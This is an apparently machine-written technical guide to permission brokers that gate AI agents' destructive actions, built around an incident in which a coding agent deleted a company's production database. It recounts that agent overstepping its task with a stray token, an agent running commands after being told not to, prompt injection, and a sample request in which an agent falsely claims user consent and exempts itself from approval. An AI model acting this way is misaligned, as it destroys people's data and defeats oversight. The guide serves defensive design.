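# Permission brokers for AI agents: approving and logging destructive actions

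## What a permission broker is and what it is for

A permission broker is a service that holds the permissions an AI agent needs to take destructive actions. It grants them for one request at a time, after a rule, a second model or a person has approved that request, and it records each step. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. It reads files, runs commands and uses cloud services. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. The program around the model, called the orchestrator, passes the call on and returns the result. It may also direct other agents.

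A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables something and is hard or impossible to undo. Most of an agent's tool calls are not destructive, and a broker can let them pass. The broker is for the few calls where a mistake could cause a company to lose its data.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, one such call deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April. The call came from Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent found a credential that did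 not match and tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token from a file unrelated to the task. By Crane's account, it took nine seconds and a single call to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send the provider commands, to remove the volume with the production data and, as far as he could tell, its backups.

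PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took about 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. Railway kept a second set of backups off site for disasters such as a data-centre failure. Crane wrote his post before the restoration, so his statement that the backups were gone describes what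 he could see that weekend. Still, PocketOS got its data back because Railway happened to hold copies that PocketOS did not know it could count on, which is not a safe basis for planning.

The accounts of the token differ. Crane says that he created it to add and remove custom web domains, that nothing in Railway's steps for creating a token warned him it could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, agrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine. But he says the token had account-wide scope, and that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project. He concedes that the token-creation flow did not make the right choice obvious. Cooper told ABC News that the agent had been "granted" a token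 with full permissions, which suggests that someone gave it the token deliberately, but neither Crane's post nor the blog of Cooper's own company supports that reading.

Crane seems to be right on one point. The token scopes that Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, and he mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps that log in on a user's behalf, so a token that worked only for domains was apparently not available. But the dispute is about who should have narrowed the token. For the design of a broker, it matters more that a working key was stored on disk with far more authority than its owner had in mind, and both written accounts agree on that. Such a key is a standing credential, which works at any time without anyone making a fresh decision.

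A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion without a broker, since the job in staging required no deletions in production. Security engineers call the principle of giving every program only the rights its job requires least privilege. It is not enough when the job sometimes includes deletion. An agent that cleans up old storage has to be able to delete volumes, and limiting its token's scope cannot ensure that it deletes only the right ones. A person or program has to check each case, and a broker ensures this happens before the deletion.

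### Why an instruction is not a limit

The agent at PocketOS had been told to be careful. In text that Crane reproduces, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive or irreversible commands in git, the version-control program, unless the user asks for them. Crane says this rule matches both Cursor's system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions, placed ahead of the user's) and his own project's rules.

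Read strictly, the rule did not cover the case, because a call to Railway's API is not a git command. A sensible colleague would have extended the rule without being asked, and Crane plainly expected the agent to do the same. One weakness of a rule in prose is that the model has to work out how it applies to each new situation, and sometimes gets this wrong. Better wording helps only so much, because system prompts are, as Crane accurately puts it, "advisory, not enforcing". The model receives a rule such as "never delete" as text, alongside the task, the contents of files and the latest error message. The rule makes some outputs less likely but none impossible, and no component outside the model checks the finished tool call against it. Railway's servers received a valid token with a valid request, and by Abdelwahab's account the API at the time required nothing else to run an operation.

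The agent's "confession" was the most widely repeated part of the story, and it got more weight than it deserves. Crane asked the model why it had deleted the volume, and it gave a plausible explanation, as models do when asked why, but that explanation is not a record of what led to the call. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security finds the explanation revealing and concludes that the incident was an access control failure. Guccione's company sells access control, but his conclusion holds even without the confession, because the token allowed the deletion.

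Text from outsiders can reach the model by the same channel as the owner's rules. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that the model takes as an instruction, although its author has no right to instruct it. None of the accounts suggests that this happened at PocketOS. The agent there seems to have made an ordinary bad guess. The difference has a limited effect on the design of a broker, because a check outside the model can judge the requested action on its merits, whether the request was caused by a mistake or a planted instruction.

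### Where the idea comes from

Computer security faced this problem long before language models existed. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) identified the main threat as a user who has legitimate access to the machine and can run his own programs on it. An agent is in much the same position, though Anderson assumed the user was malicious, and an agent more often does harm by mistake.

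Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user behind it may do. He set three requirements for the mechanism:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson pointed out that, under the second requirement, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. Builders of brokers tend to discover this late. If a deployment script has its own deletion token, someone has to examine it as closely as the broker. The PocketOS case shows the danger of an exception. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older API path that the agent used did not.

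GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, failed the third requirement because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to test fully. A large language model falls much further short, which is a good reason to keep models out of the part of a broker that enforces decisions, even where a model helps to make them. Anderson was also sceptical of hiring attackers to test a system. They may find a flaw, but the owner learns very little if they fail, because the result depends on who was on the team.

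A reference monitor alone would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. It checks each access against a list of authorisations, and by that standard the deletion was authorised. It has no step at which someone asks whether the deletion makes sense. Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* introduced that idea. It described the protected subsystem, which bundles programs and data together so that outsiders can reach the data only by calling fixed entry points. The owner of the data can program any condition into those entry points, such as allowing a file to change only if two users agree. The paper's glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which leaves room for human judgement about whether they need it. A permission broker is very nearly a protected subsystem with a prescript at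 its entry point.

The 1975 paper is better known for its list of design principles, several of which apply directly to brokers. *Complete mediation*, which *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. *Fail-safe defaults* means that access depends on permission, so a broker refuses or holds back any privileged request that no rule covers. *Separation of privilege* requires two keys held by different people or programs, so the model that proposes a deletion can hold at most one. The blog Shostack + Friends (2005) reprints the reason, which is that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to defeat the lock. For an agent, accidents include bad guesses, and deception includes prompt injection.

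*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about a decade earlier at Tymshare, a time-sharing company. The operating system let Tymshare's compiler write to the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing data was lost.

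Hardy argues that no line of the compiler was wrong. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. He called this kind of program a confused deputy, meaning one with legitimate rights that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. Tymshare first patched the system so that the compiler could switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and authorise its use, so that a program can act only on objects for which it has been given capabilities.

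An agent that holds its owner's token while it reads text from strangers is a deputy of this kind. The broker could be one too, because it has real deletion rights and takes requests from a model. If it carries out each request merely because its own rights suffice, it repeats the compiler's mistake, so it has to check what the requester is allowed to do.

Working systems have used parts of this design for decades. On Unix machines, sudo lets a user run a command with another account's rights if a configuration file permits it, and logs the call. Since 2002, OpenSSH, the common remote-login server, has split its work between a process with few rights, which handles network data, and a small privileged process, which answers a short list of requests. An attacker who takes over the first process must still go through the second to use its privileges. ChromeOS has a service named permission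 broker. The browser cannot directly open certain hardware devices, so it sends a request to the service, which returns an open connection to that one device if its rules allow it.

These programs follow fixed rules about who may do what, which works well when the same request is always safe or always unsafe. A broker for agents has to handle requests whose safety depends on the state of the target at that moment. Sudo does ask for a password, but in its usual set-up it then accepts further commands for several minutes without asking again. Entering the password therefore shows that a person is present, but it is little evidence that they have considered the second command.

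### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical company has an agent delete unneeded data from its cloud storage. The agent asks to delete a storage volume named vol-81 as "unused staging", but the storage service's records show that production also uses it. If the agent held a standing credential, it could delete the volume within seconds, whereas a broker between the agent and the storage service would put the request through five steps.

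1. Request. The agent writes a tool call that names the operation (delete), the target (vol-81) and a reason ("unused staging"). The orchestrator passes it to the broker. Neither the agent nor the orchestrator has a key that could delete the volume.
2. Check. The broker establishes which agent is asking and on whose behalf. It then writes its own typed statement of the action, the request record, which leaves out the agent's free text, and looks up vol-81 in the storage service's records. There it finds the link to production.
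3. Decision. The broker applies its policy, the rules by which it allows a request, refuses it or sends it for approval. If the rules do not settle the matter, an approver decides, who may be a person or a second model. The approver sees a description of the pending action, the approval card, with production listed among the users of the volume.
4. Execution. After a refusal, nothing happens to the volume. After an approval the broker creates a grant, a limited and expiring right to delete vol-81 and nothing else, and the deletion runs under that grant. This temporary increase in rights is an elevation.
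5. Log entry. The broker records the request, the decision and the outcome in an audit log that the agent cannot alter. Refused requests go in as well.

Before the deletion, the broker in this example reads one fact from a source that the agent does not write to. The broker doesn't have to be more capable than the agent to do this, but the protection is only as good as the source. If the storage service's records had left out the link to production, the approver would have seen a card for an unused staging volume and reasonably approved it.

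### Sandboxes and confirmation prompts

People often mistake two other safeguards for a broker. One is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's software can reach. It works well for keeping an agent away from things it never needs, and a sandbox without the stray token file would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But its rules cover what the agent can reach, rather than what it does there. If the agent can reach the storage service and has a key to it, deleting vol-81 looks much like deleting a volume that really is unused. Blocking the service would stop the clean-up agent from working. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished similarly between systems that only isolate their users and systems with controlled sharing, and noted that a user in pure isolation might as well have a private computer. In practice a broker also needs a sandbox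 to keep the agent from reaching the storage service by some other route.

A confirmation prompt inside the agent's own program leaves the credential on the agent's side, whereas a broker keeps it out of the agent's reach. The prompt is still the more tempting substitute because many coding tools already have one. The program stops before a risky command and asks the user to approve it, and the user may even see the same question that a broker would show. But only the program's own check holds the action back, and a change of settings can turn that check off or a bug can skip it. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent went on executing commands after the user had typed an order to run nothing. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, the setting meant to keep the agent from making changes until the user approves. Crane's post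 does not record whether Cursor asked anyone for approval before the call to Railway.

If a broker fails to request approval for a deletion, it does not go ahead, because the agent has no permission to delete anything until the broker issues a grant. This holds only if the agent cannot access another working credential that allows the deletion.

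## Making the broker the only holder of destructive rights

The first step is therefore to find every standing credential the agent can reach, such as the stray token at PocketOS, and remove its destructive rights.

### Finding and removing standing credentials

Making the broker the only holder of destructive rights is usually a bigger job than it looks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 28.65 million new secrets (passwords, keys and tokens written directly into files) in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The exact figures deserve some caution because GitGuardian uses its own data and sells tools that find such secrets. By its count, a company's internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret, and about 28% of incidents start outside repositories, in places such as Slack and Jira. An agent that searches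 old chats and tickets for context can read the keys people pasted there.

Connecting an agent to its tools tends to add more credentials. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. It partly blames popular set-up guides that tell users to paste a key straight into the file. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security architecture for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user of the machine could read, and in the agents' own workspaces. Credentials can also be exposed on build servers. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised in one supply-chain attack and found that 59% were automated build machines.

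Even after the file is deleted, the key works until the service that issued it revokes it, and a copy often survives in the repository's history. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The safe order is to create a narrower replacement for the legitimate work that used the key, switch that work over, and then revoke the old key at the issuer. If the provider offers no token narrow enough, the broker has to be the only holder of the broad one.

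Some rights are destructive only indirectly. An agent that can create tokens can create one that permits deleting volumes. An agent that can edit a deployment script can use it to delete volumes if the build server runs the script with deletion rights. In its security guidance for agents, Microsoft warns that several roles that look reasonable separately can combine into a high-impact chain of actions. Microsoft says this happens when a team gives an agent a broad read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants wider access than intended because redesigning the role would take longer.

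### A test for what remains

A search for secrets finds only those that match its patterns, so it makes sense to check the storage service's permission records too. These should show every account, role and token that can delete a volume or give someone else that right. Each entry should be the broker, an emergency account, or something the company can show the agent can't use.

After the review of the permission records, an engineer works in the agent's real environment with the broker switched off and tries to delete a disposable volume using everything the agent can read or run. Every attempt should fail. The review has to come first because, as with Anderson's hired attackers, a failed attempt proves little. Both checks need repeating whenever somebody adds a tool or changes the environment, since either change can reintroduce credentials.

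The engineer in this test stands in for a model that has gone completely wrong. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) calls the standard the untrusted-model property. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the agent must not be able to exceed its delegated authority or use a stolen credential outside its own workload, and it must leave an attributable trail. The standard is useful because it doesn't require estimating how often the model misbehaves. But an agent can meet it and still get vol-81 deleted if the broker approves the request.

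### Executing the action or issuing a token

Once only the broker can delete volumes, it can either carry out a deletion itself or issue a short-lived token that the storage service checks.

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker of the executing kind. For vol-81 its protocol would run as follows:

1. The orchestrator opens a session. The broker learns from the operating system which process is calling, so the caller cannot simply claim to be someone else.
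2. The agent requests the right to perform one kind of action within stated limits.
3. The broker's policy grants the request, refuses it or demands a further approval.
4. After a grant, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls.
5. The agent sends the deletion request with the handle. The broker compares the request with the limits, adds the secret key and makes the call to the storage service.
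6. The broker returns the result and records the transaction.

For web requests, the broker in CapSeal checks the method, host and path first, then the size and headers, and finally whether the body has the permitted structure. It rejects any authorisation header that the agent supplies. It uses the key only after these checks.

Jin and colleagues considered instead letting the agent request signatures from the broker, which would keep the private key for SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote machines. They rejected this because an agent that can get signatures at any time has much of the power of one that holds the key, and limits on how it uses them are hard to enforce. So the broker runs the remote command itself, from an approved template, after comparing the server's identity key with a stored copy.

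Simpler proxies only hide the key from the agent. *Caging the Agents* puts a second program beside each agent, which adds the keys to outgoing requests and enforces rate limits, a list of permitted destinations and a maximum size. Someone who takes over the agent can use the proxy but doesn't get the keys. This is an improvement, but the deletion of vol-81 would pass all three limits because it is one small request to a permitted destination. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a similar result for a commercial vault. Agent code completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated destinations received none. The test used read-only requests in the authors' own account, and the paper lists action authorisation and human approval among the remaining risks.

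In the token design the steps are different:

1. The broker approves the deletion.
2. It signs a token that names the agent, the operation, vol-81 and the storage service, and that expires a minute or so later.
3. The orchestrator sends the deletion request and the token to the storage service.
4. The storage service verifies the signature, the expiry time and the limits, and deletes the volume if the request matches.

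The main argument for this design is that the service holding the data does its own check. Microsoft recommends that downstream services check roles and scope on every call, because otherwise any integration that trusts the orchestrator becomes the weakest point. Traffic also doesn't pass through the broker, which holds only one signing key, whereas a broker that executes actions itself may need a key for every service.

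The design works only if the service supports limits as narrow as a single volume, which many do not, and checks them properly. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that over 40% exposed tools with no authentication and that all 119 tested servers using the OAuth standard had at least one authentication flaw. Until the token expires, a usable right also exists outside the broker.

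An executing broker works with a service's existing interface, gives the agent no usable credential, and sends the same request that it checked, but someone has to write and maintain code for every operation it supports. It seems the better default for destructive actions, because there are few of them and they are rarely urgent. Tokens suit a company that runs its own storage service and can build the checks into it. The two designs can also be combined. If a cloud provider issues short-lived tokens, the broker can obtain one for vol-81 and use it to carry out the request, so even the broker doesn't need to keep a permanent key to every volume.

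### Identity and token limits

In either design, the broker has to identify the agent making each request. Microsoft advises giving each agent its own identity, with a stated purpose and a named owner. If several agents share a secret, nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted, and revoking access is slow and incomplete. The infrastructure has to supply the identity, because the model can write any name into a request. For example, a platform can issue a certificate to a running program after checking what the program is and where it runs. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's key in hardware, so that nobody can copy it, and adding a mandate signed by a person.

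The broker also needs to know whom the agent is acting for. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a mechanism for this called token exchange. It is part of OAuth, the family of standards behind most access tokens on the web. A program presents a token for the person it serves, and optionally one for itself, and a server returns a new token. The new token can express impersonation, in which case the storage service cannot distinguish the agent from the user, or delegation, in which case the token names both the user and the agent. A broker should use delegation, because with impersonation the storage service's log would show that the user deleted vol-81.

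Each exchange can add the previous actor to a nested list in the token. The standard, though, requires the receiving service to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main contents, and to treat earlier actors as information. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that recording a chain of delegation is different from narrowing it. A server may issue a narrower token at each exchange, but the standard does not require it to. The standard also does not link the old token to the new one, so if the company revokes the agent's original token, tokens already obtained from it may keep working unless someone has built revocation to follow the chain. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the token in one of the standard's examples lasts 60 seconds. The conventions are still unsettled. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft from April, notes that existing specifications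 lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token.

A second standard, *RFC 8707* by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, limits where a token works. The requesting program can name the service it wants the token for, and the server can then restrict the token to that service. *RFC 8707* encourages requesting a token for one service at a time, because a bearer token works for anyone who has it, so each service that receives one can use it at all the others it covers. A token for several services also allows every requested operation at each of them. If an agent asks for "read" and "delete" at a staging service and a production service, it gets deletion in production even if it wanted only to read there.

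A third standard, *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues), limits who can use the token by tying it to a key pair. The holder must sign a fresh proof for each request with the private key, so a thief who has only the token cannot produce the proof. The private key must be kept where the agent's code cannot use it, or a hijacked agent can produce valid proofs too. The proof includes the request's method and address, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash of the token, but not the request's body. If the storage service expects the volume's name in the body, the proof does not identify whether the request is for vol-80 or vol-81. The token itself must therefore contain the restriction to vol-81, and the storage service must compare that restriction with the body.

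### Passing rights to a sub-agent

An orchestrator that directs several agents may pass part of a task to a sub-agent. If it also passes on its own token unchanged, the sub-agent can do everything the orchestrator can. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two ways to give the sub-agent narrower rights. The orchestrator can use token exchange to get a more limited token from a central server, or it can use a token format that any holder can restrict without contacting the issuer.

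Macaroons are the best-known format of the second kind. The issuer has a secret key k and computes a signature s₀ = HMAC(k, id), where id identifies the token and HMAC is a keyed hash function that is infeasible to reverse. To add a restriction c₁, such as "only vol-81", the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and gives the sub-agent id, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The sub-agent can add a restriction c₂ in the same way, but it can't remove c₁ because it would need s₀, which it can't work out from s₁. The issuer knows k, so it can recompute the signature and confirm that no restriction has been removed.

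*CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons because contacting the central identity service at every step creates a bottleneck. It also points out that cryptography does not solve the problem of choosing the restrictions. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, and no finite list of privileges captures every request exactly. For example, "Tidy up the old staging data" does not specify a definite set of volumes.

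In *AgentCap* (2026), the verifier follows the chain from the last token to the first. At each step it checks that the signature is valid, that the right has only narrowed, and that nobody has revoked it, without relying on earlier results. The system treats a request for wider rights as malformed, and rules determine which types of agent may delegate to which and how many times. Checking revocation requires up-to-date information, so a service that has to respect it needs the central service again and cannot work entirely offline. This hardly matters for deletions, because the broker has to decide on each one anyway and an extra query takes very little time compared with a human approval.

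Narrowing also fails to control rights that only one agent may use. Suppose the company allows the deletion of one of two backup copies, and the orchestrator gives that right to two sub-agents. If each deletes a different copy, both backups are gone, though neither agent has exceeded its token. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes the general point that two holders can have the same narrow right when only one unit is left to use, and that offline narrowing cannot decide between them. The broker therefore has to keep the count itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, names run-time enforcement and limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unresolved gaps.

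### A broker under attack

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker from most of these parts and attacked it. Each agent has a workload identity, and each delegation produces a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model. The program is about 160 lines of Python, small enough to meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the mechanism completely.

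For comparison they wrote a default runtime that gives one broad token to the first agent, passes it unchanged to sub-agents and lets the model decide what it may do. They ran four threats against both:

- a confused deputy, in which planted text leads an agent to misuse rights it legitimately has
- the theft and reuse of a token
- an agent that planted text leads to acquire or use rights beyond its task
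- a compromised sub-agent with more rights than its task needs

All four attacks succeeded against the default runtime, but the broker blocked them all. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction, using an expired token and delegating a token that the agent did not hold. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 randomised scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 of the environment's 8,100 actions through the broker, compared with all of them without it.

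The figures are less impressive than they look. The authors chose the size of the synthetic environment, 8,100 actions, and the tasks, which averaged 1.5. A bigger environment would have given a bigger contrast, as they acknowledge in saying that the ratio is not the main result. The experiment supports the claim that a sub-agent's reach depends on its task and no longer on the size of the company's systems. The 200,000 rejected tokens are reassuring about programming errors, but any correctly implemented signature should withstand random guessing.

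The test used no live model, and the broker is not yet connected to the agent frameworks examined in the paper. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not released the test implementation, so outsiders cannot rerun the test. They report one successful attack, in which a thief uses a stolen token by also presenting the victim's workload identity. Tying tokens to a holder is therefore only as secure as the system that establishes the holder's identity.

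In the case of the confused deputy, the broker can stop an agent from misusing a right only when the misuse goes beyond the grant. If a grant covers deleting vol-81, an agent that has been hijacked or has guessed wrong can still delete it. The test shows that a small program outside the model can confine an agent to its grant, but it did not cover whether the grant was a good idea.

### Temporary rights and shrinking rights

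Microsoft advises keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on its rights. The agent normally has a minimal role. When a workflow needs more, the agent receives a temporary role, a short-lived token or approval for a single action, and it returns to the minimal role automatically when the workflow ends. The return must be automatic because temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. Microsoft also recommends separate roles for reading and writing, with additional approval for deletions. The clean-up agent could then list volumes with its ordinary role and need elevated rights only to delete one.

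Cloudflare, a network-services company, has a stricter rule, which Silverlock describes in *The Agent Access Model* on the company's blog. The rule sets a ceiling on the agent's rights before the task starts. The ceiling includes only rights that an approved task template, the person who started the task and the agent service all allow, and the data's owners can reduce it further. During the task, the rights can only shrink, through a mechanism Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. Certain events, such as reading protected data, remove rights that policy has specified in advance, and the agent does not see the data until every enforcement point has confirmed the change. Only a new task started in a fresh environment can have the lost rights.

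Silverlock designed the ratchet mainly to prevent data leaks. In his example, a finance agent loses its route to a vendor's support desk as soon as it receives a protected report. The agent later follows instructions planted in a ledger and tries to send the account history to that desk, but the attempt fails. The same mechanism could protect storage by removing a clean-up agent's right to request deletions once it has read a web page or a message from outside the company.

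The two pieces of advice conflict when a task needs more access than expected. Microsoft's scheme would let an approver elevate the agent in the middle of the workflow, while Cloudflare's lets a person release a high-risk action only if it was already under the ceiling. If the clean-up task's ceiling covers only volumes that the storage service's records link to staging alone, vol-81 is outside it, and the broker refuses without asking anyone. This protects against a tired approver as well as a mistaken agent. It will also interrupt some work, and Silverlock concedes that a broad ratchet policy will block harmless actions too. His article describes an architecture but reports no trial of it, so it is unknown how often this would happen. For deletions, the stricter rule seems worth trying first, because a person can start a new task in minutes, while restoring a production volume may take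 days or prove impossible.

### The costs of a single holder

Concentrating the rights in the broker makes it what Jin and colleagues call a high-value target. They suggest running its sensitive parts in a trusted execution environment, a section of the processor that other software on the machine cannot read. Their basic design puts the agent and the broker on the same machine and assumes that the attacker has no administrator rights there. A broker for production data is safer on a separate machine. Its account should also have limited permissions. If the account can delete volumes but not their backups, someone who takes over the broker can cause an outage but cannot destroy the last copy. The company also has to control who can edit the policy, because anyone who can change it can approve their own deletion requests.

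The second drawback is reduced availability. When the broker, its policy store or its approval service is down, every destructive request must be refused. Silverlock requires the same of the system that his enforcement points share, and his design blocks the response if even one confirmation is missing. Letting requests through during an outage would give an attacker a reason to cause one. Refusing a deletion usually does little harm. For example, an unused staging volume costs only a little more if it is kept until the next day. In the token design, tokens that the broker has already issued still work during an outage, which is another reason to keep their lifetimes short.

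Companies need emergency access, often called break-glass access, for urgent deletions when the broker is unavailable. For example, a full disk may be stopping production, or a volume may be exposing customer data to the public. This access is a standing credential of the kind that the rest of the work removes. By Anderson's second requirement, it must meet the same standard as the broker.

The credential should belong to people, not agents. It should be kept where no agent's machine can reach it, such as on a hardware key in a safe, and using it should require two people, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege. When someone uses the credential, the storage service should immediately alert others and record what that person does, because the broker's log may be down too. Afterwards, the company replaces the credential and reviews each action. If a team uses the credential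 every week, its broker is too slow or too strict, and the team should fix it.

Stopping the agent in an emergency should be much easier than deleting something. Anyone on call should be able to disable an agent's identity or halt all grants on their own, since a mistaken halt causes only some delay. Microsoft advises practising this in advance, including rotating credentials and reversing unwanted changes. A rehearsal is also the easiest way to check whether disabling the identity invalidates the tokens the agent already has.

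## Checking requests that the model has written

The model writes the request that the broker has to decide on. A broker that accepts the request without checking it becomes a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. To avoid this, the broker has to treat everything in the request as an unverified claim, get the facts from another source, and show the approver its own description of the action.

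Suppose the team in the vol-81 example designed the request form for convenience and let the agent fill in everything the broker might want to know. The agent's request, also invented, could look like this:

```json
{
  "operation": "delete_volume",
  "target": "vol-81",
  "environment": "staging",
  "reason": "unused staging",
  "user_consent": "owner asked for this",
  "risk": "low",
  "approval_needed": false,
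  "reusable_rule": "allow delete_volume in staging"
}
```

The broker has to check such a request in the same way whether a mistake or prompt injection produced it.

### What the agent may fill in

The broker has to get the operation and the target from the agent, but the agent supplies only their names. A tool named "tidy_storage" may delete volumes, and a tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything, so a broker that judges by name may let a deletion through as maintenance. The broker should keep its own table of what each tool does. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe such a broker, ASU (Agent Step-Up), which they built to test approval designs. Its policy file assigns each tool to a class of effect, such as read, write, delete or pay. ASU also flags any call that passes program code to an interpreter, because the tool's name then doesn't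 show what the call will do.

The target can be ambiguous too. One volume may have a display name, an alias and a permanent identifier, and two accounts may each have a volume with the same name. If the broker checks one volume and the storage service deletes another, the check does not protect the deleted volume. The broker should look up the permanent identifier in the storage service's records and use only that identifier from then on.

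The broker also has to check whether the person the agent works for may delete this volume. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, recommends a similar check for handles, the identifiers a server issues so that later calls can refer to, say, an open database transaction. The model copies the handle from one call to the next, so it is another field the model writes. For servers that authenticate their callers, the specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability" and advises checking the caller's authorisation on every call.

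The request doesn't need a field for the environment, because the broker can look up which environments use vol-81 in the storage service's records. If the broker instead accepts "staging" from the request, a rule such as "agents may delete staging volumes" protects production only when the agent has identified the environment correctly. However, the storage service's records can also contain text from the agent. If the clean-up agent can edit a volume's labels, a label that reads "staging" is no better evidence than the request. The broker should prefer facts that the storage service establishes itself, such as which machines have the volume attached. For every other fact, the broker's builders should find out who can change it.

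The broker's rules should not depend on the reason a model gives for a request, because a model can write a plausible reason for almost any action. But if the model says a volume is unused, the broker can check that claim against the volume's attachments and recent activity.

A claim that the user has agreed is more dangerous because it seems to make further checks unnecessary. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study by Shapira and colleagues, in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset confirmed it twice, but that person was not the owner. In the ASU tests, when an agent falsely claimed that a user had asked for a change, the policy allowed a write to memory without approval under every approval design tested. The broker has to receive consent directly from the user, for example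 through a signed-in session that the agent can't write to. The consent also has to cover the specific action. For example, a user who typed "clean up staging" has not agreed to delete a volume that production uses.

The broker should use the request's effect, the records and its own policy to determine how risky the request is and whether it needs approval. If it relied on the agent's risk label or statement that no approval is necessary, the agent could exempt itself from the check. The broker can still hold a request for approval when the agent marks it as high risk, since a false alarm only causes some delay, but it should ignore a label of "low".

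A proposed reusable rule can do the most harm because it stays in force after the request. An approver who accepts "allow delete_volume in staging" while thinking of one volume has also approved later deletions, for which the agent would again supply the environment. In ASU, the broker itself writes any reusable grant, based on the request that the user approved. The grant can leave amounts and free text open within limits, but all other arguments, including recipients, accounts, paths and web addresses, keep their approved values. It covers one tool in one session and has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

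Even with these limits, reusable grants had mixed results in simulations where the agent tried to extend an approval to a new recipient. When the simulated approver read the cards but sometimes missed a detail, offering grants reduced the success rate of these attempts from 0.20 to 0.00. When the approver was careless, the rate rose from 0.30 to 0.70, because one careless approval also covered the later uses. A broker for destructive actions can leave out the field for reusable grants, because a deletion grant can't be reused if its target has to stay fixed. The agent can delete vol-81 only once, for example.

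### Tool descriptions and "destructive" hints

The agent chooses its tools from descriptions that come with them, and these often come from third-party MCP servers. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. It can also carry annotations, including four hints about its behaviour. In a post from March, Model Context Protocol (2026) sets out the hints and the values that a client, the program that connects to the server, should assume if they are missing:

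| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may be destructive and not merely add something | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true |

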